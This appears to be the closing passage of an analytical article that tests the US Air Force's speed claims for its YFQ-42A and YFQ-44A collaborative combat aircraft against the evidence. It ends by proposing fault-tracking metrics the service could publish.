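| Less than 18 months from contract to first flight | True of the YFQ-42A, at about 16 months; the YFQ-44A took about 18 |
| Less than two years from concept to flight testing | Depends on when the concept began; Helfrich traces the programme to earlier Air Force research |
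| Production contracts four months early | In February, Helfrich expected a decision by the end of the year; it came in June |
| Engineers can replace the mission software quickly | An aircraft switched products in flight; this does not show how quickly engineers can correct a fault |
| Operators can have a fix by the next morning | Jensen calls this a dream that may be some way off |
| Early experiments find problems sooner | The official accounts give no count of problems and no comparison |

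The programme has a good record of keeping to its plans. In February the panel promised aircraft for the experimental unit within months, an F-22 directing a real CCA by the end of the year, and steps towards firing weapons, and all of these happened. But a programme's teams could meet every date and learn little if they chose only events they expected to succeed.

In one cycle of failure and repair with public dates, General Atomics resumed YFQ-42A flights 45 days after a crash. That seems quick after the loss of a new aircraft, but it is a single case, and the crash exposed a fault that testing was meant to find without losing an aircraft.

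To show that experimentation speeds up learning, the Air Force would need to record when each fault entered the software, when someone found it, and when a repair passed tests on new cases. It could then compare the faults that the experimental unit found with those found in conventional testing. It could protect operational security by publishing only the totals and typical delays, which would still let outsiders judge the claim.
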